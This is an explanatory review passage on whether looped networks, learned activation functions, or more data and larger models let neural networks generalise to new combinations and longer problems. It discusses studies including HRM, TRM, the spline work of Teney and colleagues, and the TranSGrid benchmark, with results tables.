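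The original Sudoku and maze tests used new puzzles of the same size and kind as in training. For ARC-AGI, the network trained on the example pairs of the puzzles it was tested on, though not on the grids it had to complete. None of these tests measured out-of-distribution generalisation to longer or larger problems. ARC Prize found that HRM could not use example pairs at test time. HRM received a code identifying each puzzle and had to learn during training which rule belonged to which code, so it could not attempt a puzzle whose code it had never seen. Trained only on the examples from the evaluation puzzles, without the other 560 tasks, it still scored 31%. Most of its score therefore came from learning the particular puzzles in the test.

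### Looping under controlled conditions

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained these networks with matched data and added out-of-distribution tests. In their arithmetic task, the network is given numbers and a result and must fill in the missing operations. For instance, "3 4 ? 2 ?" with the result 10 requires multiplying 3 by 4 and then subtracting 2. Results lay between 0 and 101 in training and from 102 to 201 in the out-of-distribution test. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers. URM is the *Universal Reasoning Model*, another looped network from 2025, and the last network is Shakhvalieva and colleagues' own.

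| Network | Arithmetic, results up to 101 | Arithmetic, results from 102 | Sudoku | Maze | ARC-AGI-1, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 78.5 | 7.5 | 18.3 | 8.0 | 33.5 |
| HRM | 92.0 | 13.8 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 40.3 |
| TRM | 98.8 | 36.2 | 87.4 | 80.0 | 44.6 |
| URM | 95.6 | 28.5 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 53.3 |
| New looped network | 96.3 | 71.2 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 59.5 |

Every looped network did better than the ordinary Transformer on all five tests, by a wide margin on Sudoku and mazes. But the looped networks also used more computation. With 16 rounds, TRM does 84 times as much work per answer as the eight-layer ordinary Transformer, and the new network does 96 times as much, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation alone. On ARC-AGI-1, the ordinary Transformer was only about seven points behind HRM.

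A separate experiment shows how much the out-of-distribution scores depend on the training method. Training traces each error back through the network's calculations to work out how each weight contributed to it. In a looped network this takes a lot of computation and becomes unstable, so researchers usually trace the error through only the last few loops. Each round of the new network has four outer cycles of two inner updates each. Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied only how far back they traced the error, keeping the network, data, seed and number of loops fixed.

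| Outer cycles traced back | One inner update in each, results up to 101 | One inner update in each, results from 102 | Two inner updates in each, results up to 101 | Two inner updates in each, results from 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 13.9 | 98.1 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 99.5 | 7.9 | 96.3 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 99.6 | 8.8 | 95.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 99.3 | 65.5 | 89.1 | 59.9 |

In-distribution accuracy stayed between 89% and 99.6%, while out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 8% to 71%. The worst setting barely beat the ordinary Transformer's 7.5%, although the network looped as many times as in the best one. The three settings with the highest in-distribution scores included the two worst out of distribution. Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain some of the irregularity. The 71.2% in the comparison with HRM and TRM is the best of these eight results, so that comparison favours the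 new network.

Other training choices mattered too. In the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a fixed rule, the network must predict the grid after a given number of steps. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 63% to 38% when Shakhvalieva and colleagues computed each weight update from four smaller batches instead of one large batch, although both procedures nominally use the same examples per update. Sharing weights between the slow and fast modules made no consistent difference, which agrees with the earlier results on HRM.

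Extra rounds at test time had extended the chains of facts, but otherwise they helped mainly on arithmetic and Sudoku. In one run on the Game of Life, accuracy rose by about two points over the first few rounds, then stayed flat or fell slightly up to round 24. This was true even when the network had to predict ten steps further from the same starting grid than it had in training.

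## Does tuning or enlarging a Transformer replace built-in structure?

Models with recurrence, repeated layers or pair states beat the ordinary Transformer on many of the tasks covered so far. The Transformer might catch up if researchers adjusted its details to the task, or gave it more weights and more varied training data. On COGS, better training settings helped a great deal, but extra weights did not.

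### Learning the non-linear functions

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tuned a part of the Transformer that researchers usually leave alone. The feed-forward network in each layer computes

$$x \leftarrow W' \phi(Wx + b) + b'$$

Training adjusts $W$, $W'$, $b$ and $b'$ but not the function $\phi$, which acts on each number separately. This function is usually the GeLU, a smoothed rectifier. The shape of $\phi$ influences which rules are easy to learn and how the network extrapolates.

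In the first stage of their method, Teney and colleagues replace the GeLU with a spline, a chain of straight segments between about 120 evenly spaced points. Another spline replaces the exponential function inside the softmax. They train the network's weights on most of the training data and the heights of the points on a held-out part, typically a fifth, which makes it harder for the splines to help only with memorising. On the small algorithmic tasks, they train eight networks with different seeds side by side using the same splines, so each spline has to work with more than one set of weights.

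In the second stage, they freeze the splines, discard the weights and train new networks from scratch in the ordinary way. The new networks have as many trainable weights as the standard Transformer and use the width, depth and learning rate that worked best for it, so these settings do not put the baseline at a disadvantage. Unlike the GeLU, though, the splines carry information about the task.

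Teney and colleagues tested learned functions on eight small tasks, with six seeds each. Networks with these functions learned two to three times as fast on four-digit addition and on nested arithmetic, such as $(2 - (6 - 1)) \times 3 = 5$ modulo 7. The standard Transformer fitted the training data for nested arithmetic perfectly but still made errors on new problems, and the learned functions closed that gap. On some tasks they also kept accuracy high in narrower networks, so a suitable function can partly replace extra weights. Nearly all of the benefit came from changing the functions in the feed-forward networks, and changing the softmax added little.

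Copying was the main test on longer inputs. The weights were trained on strings of 2 to 10 symbols and tested on strings of 16 to 20. The standard Transformer, with learned absolute positions, failed completely at the new lengths. ALiBi's distance penalty helped somewhat. Adding learned functions to ALiBi raised accuracy further and extended the gain to longer strings, but did not solve the task. These functions were splines learned in the first stage from strings of up to 15 symbols, so the design already reflected some information about longer inputs. Still, the result shows that other parts of a Transformer besides positional encoding affect length generalisation.

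### Gains that stay with their task

Teney and colleagues tested whether the learned functions improve on the GeLU across tasks by training each of the eight designs on all eight tasks and comparing its accuracy with the standard Transformer's after a fixed number of training steps. The best design for a task was usually the one learned from that task. Some gains carried over between closely related tasks, such as addition and addition with reversed digits, but many designs did worse than the standard Transformer on tasks other than their own.

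Teney and colleagues ran the same designs on every task, which gives direct evidence for a trade-off that earlier work had only suggested. However, they measured accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, which mixes learning speed with generalisation, and only the copying and bracket-matching tasks used longer test inputs. They also learned each design from a single task. Whether one set of functions could serve several tasks at once remains open, and they name this as a next step.

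On ordinary text and computer code, the gains were much smaller. A two-layer network trained on simple children's stories predicted the next token with 59.9% accuracy without any non-linear function in its feed-forward networks, 63.7% with the GeLU and 64.3% with a learned spline. Code benefited somewhat more than English. The learned functions carried over well from one dataset to another, including between English and code.

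Teney and colleagues also tested whether the gain disappears in larger networks. They learned a spline in a two-layer network and reused it in networks with up to 12 layers, trained on English web text. The table gives the average prediction error on new text over three seeds.

| Layers | Weights (millions) | Rectifier | GeLU | Learned spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 4.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
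| 4 | 105 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 133 | 3.78 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 148 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| 12 | 162 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

Going from 4 to 12 layers lowered the GeLU network's error by 0.15, while the spline lowered it by 0.04 to 0.05 at three of the five depths. Extra layers helped more than the spline on ordinary text, though the spline's advantage did not shrink steadily with depth. All these networks are tiny compared with current language models, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may disappear with more data. They also suggest that unsuitable inductive biases may be one reason models have to be so large.

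### More tasks and larger networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, make the strongest case that built-in structure is unnecessary. They used multilayer perceptrons, plain feed-forward networks with no attention, recurrence or graph. Each task is a function built from a few of $M$ weight matrices, called modules:

$$f_z(x) = \Omega\, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_{k:\, z_k \neq 0} z_k \Theta_k x \Big)$$

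The list $z$ specifies which modules $\Theta_k$ the task uses and how strongly, and $\Omega$ is the same for all tasks. The perceptron receives $x$ and a description of the task, and must return $f_z(x)$. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16 and 8,008 ways to choose six, so the training set can contain only some of the combinations.

Generalisation to held-out combinations improved with the number of training tasks, and the number needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With enough training tasks, larger networks consistently generalised better, even though they could also memorise more. This may be because, as a proof shows, a perceptron can approximate every task in the family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising every combination takes exponentially more. The proof does not show that training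 finds the compact solution, but training often did find it in these experiments.

This worked only when the training tasks covered the possibilities well enough. The perceptrons generalised poorly if one module never appeared in training, or if the modules fell into two groups that never mixed. Scores also fell when a few modules were rarely used.

An apparent counterexample from image recognition fits this condition. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and its shape, and tested them on unseen pairs. Even with four times as many training images of the same pairs, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new pairs than on familiar ones. In that experiment, each of three values of one property occurred with only one value of the other. If every red object is a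 square, more such images cannot show whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape. Redhardt and colleagues prove for their own tasks that data of this kind can fit several rules, so a perfect fit does not guarantee the right one.

More varied pairs did help in the experiments of Uselis and colleagues, where accuracy on unseen pairs rose above 90% on most datasets once training covered more than about three quarters of all pairs. Replacing their convolutional network with a Transformer brought no improvement. In both studies, the variety of combinations mattered more than the number of examples. *-CFQ* (2020) scaled up the training data for translating questions into database queries and found slower gains. More data kept helping, but new combinations stayed difficult at every training size. The study kept network size and the number of training steps fixed, so it tested only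 the effect of data.

The perceptron results show that enough varied data can replace built-in structure for one kind of systematic generalisation. The held-out tasks add up familiar modules in new combinations, but never use more modules than the training tasks do, and the order of the modules does not matter. SCAN's length split and the nested clauses of COGS also require longer or deeper combinations, which this design does not test. Architecture still mattered, since a Transformer needed fewer training tasks than a perceptron to reach the same standard.

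### A puzzle that does not state its solution

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that common benchmarks leave out part of the problem. A SCAN command such as "jump twice and walk left" names the actions and their order, so the network only has to translate it. PCFG and COGS also give the structure of the answer in the input. The parts of an input rarely interfere with one another. For example, "jump" means the same whatever comes before it.

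In their task, TranSGrid, the network receives a starting board and a target board, each a six-by-six grid of digits, and must find a sequence of moves that turns the first into the second. The ten kinds of move shift a row or column by one cell, swap neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a block of four cells. Any sequence that reaches the target counts as correct.

Moves can partly undo each other, which hides them. The table shows four moves on the first two rows of a smaller board.

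| Move | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 4 | 5 6 7 8 |
| Shift row 1 left | 2 3 4 1 | 5 6 7 8 |
| Swap the first two columns | 3 2 4 1 | 6 5 7 8 |
| Shift row 1 right | 1 3 2 4 | 6 5 7 8 |
| Swap the first two columns | 3 1 2 4 | 5 6 7 8 |

The second swap restores every row except the first, where three digits have changed places. On the full board, four random moves change about 19 of the 36 cells on average. Three changed cells therefore give a network little indication that the solution takes four moves.

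Qi and colleagues defined 12 such combinations of three to five moves and made a test set in which each problem contains up to three of them. A second, ordinary test set uses random moves. Each set has 4,800 problems with 1 to 12 moves. The networks trained on 30 million problems with 1 to 9 random moves, in which these combinations could occur only by chance. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved by seven standard Transformers. Each has the same number of encoder and decoder layers, and the table gives that number.

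| Weights (millions) | Layers | Width | Ordinary test | Special set | Special, 1–4 moves | Special, 5–8 moves | Special, 9–12 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 2 | 128 | 25.8 | 16.1 | 46.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.89 | 4 | 128 | 35.8 | 18.1 | 48.9 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 7.45 | 4 | 256 | 61.9 | 26.8 | 64.6 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| 11.13 | 6 | 256 | 71.3 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 5.4 |
| 44.29 | 6 | 512 | 73.9 | 37.7 | 78.1 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
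| 59.00 | 8 | 512 | 78.3 | 50.4 | 92.1 | 45.0 | 14.1 |
| 88.43 | 12 | 512 | 79.6 | 55.3 | 95.9 | 54.3 | 15.8 |

The largest network solved 97.7% of new random problems with at most nine moves, so most of its errors on the ordinary test set must come from the quarter of problems that are longer than any in training. Length is not the only difficulty, however, because the network solved only 54.3% of the special-set problems with five to eight moves, which are within the training range.

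Larger networks did better on every part of the special set, and the scores had not levelled off at 88 million weights. Depth helped more than width among the larger networks, though width helped more among the smallest. Doubling the width at six layers quadrupled the number of weights and raised the score on the special set by 5.7 points. Doubling the layers from six to twelve only doubled the weights but added 17.6 points. Extra layers may help because the network has to work through several moves in turn.

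### Interacting moves or missing examples

Qi and colleagues changed the special set in two ways to find out what made it hard. In one version, the moves within each problem of up to nine moves act on separate parts of the board. The largest network solved 78.4% of the problems in this version, almost as many as on the ordinary test set, although the solutions were as long as before. So interactions between moves account for most of the gap between the special set and the ordinary one.

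The other version imitates SCAN by giving the decoder every move except the last. This raised the largest network's score only from 55.3% to 65.3%. When the network could make eight attempts at each problem, its score came close to the ordinary test score, at 78.4% against 80.2%. But eight attempts are generous when only one move is missing and the board has 86 distinct moves. The evidence that spelling out the solution removes the difficulty is therefore weaker than the evidence about interacting moves.

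Neither version settles whether the Transformer lacks a suitable structure or suitable training examples. Combinations that nearly cancel are rare among random moves, and Redhardt and colleagues found that rarely used modules lower generalisation even when the network is large enough. Qi and colleagues did not train on problems that contain some of the 12 combinations and test on the others, which would help separate the two explanations.

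They also tested no recurrent, looped or graph network. Their results show how much a standard Transformer gains from size on a fixed kind of training data, but not whether another architecture would do better or whether a Transformer much larger than 88 million weights would still fail. A looped Transformer would be a natural comparison, because it could apply the same calculation once for each move.

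*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) covers much larger networks, though on different problems. It further trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of pretrained language models from Alibaba, and counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was right. After training that included 100 suitable examples combining two operations (depth two), the 4-billion-weight model solved 17.0% of new depth-two problems and the 32-billion-weight model solved 25.4%. At depths three and four, every model scored between 1.0% and 2.4%. The eightfold increase in size thus helped at the depth the models had practised, but hardly at all at greater depths. All three models are Transformers, so this comparison too does not show whether a different architecture would have done better on deeper problems.
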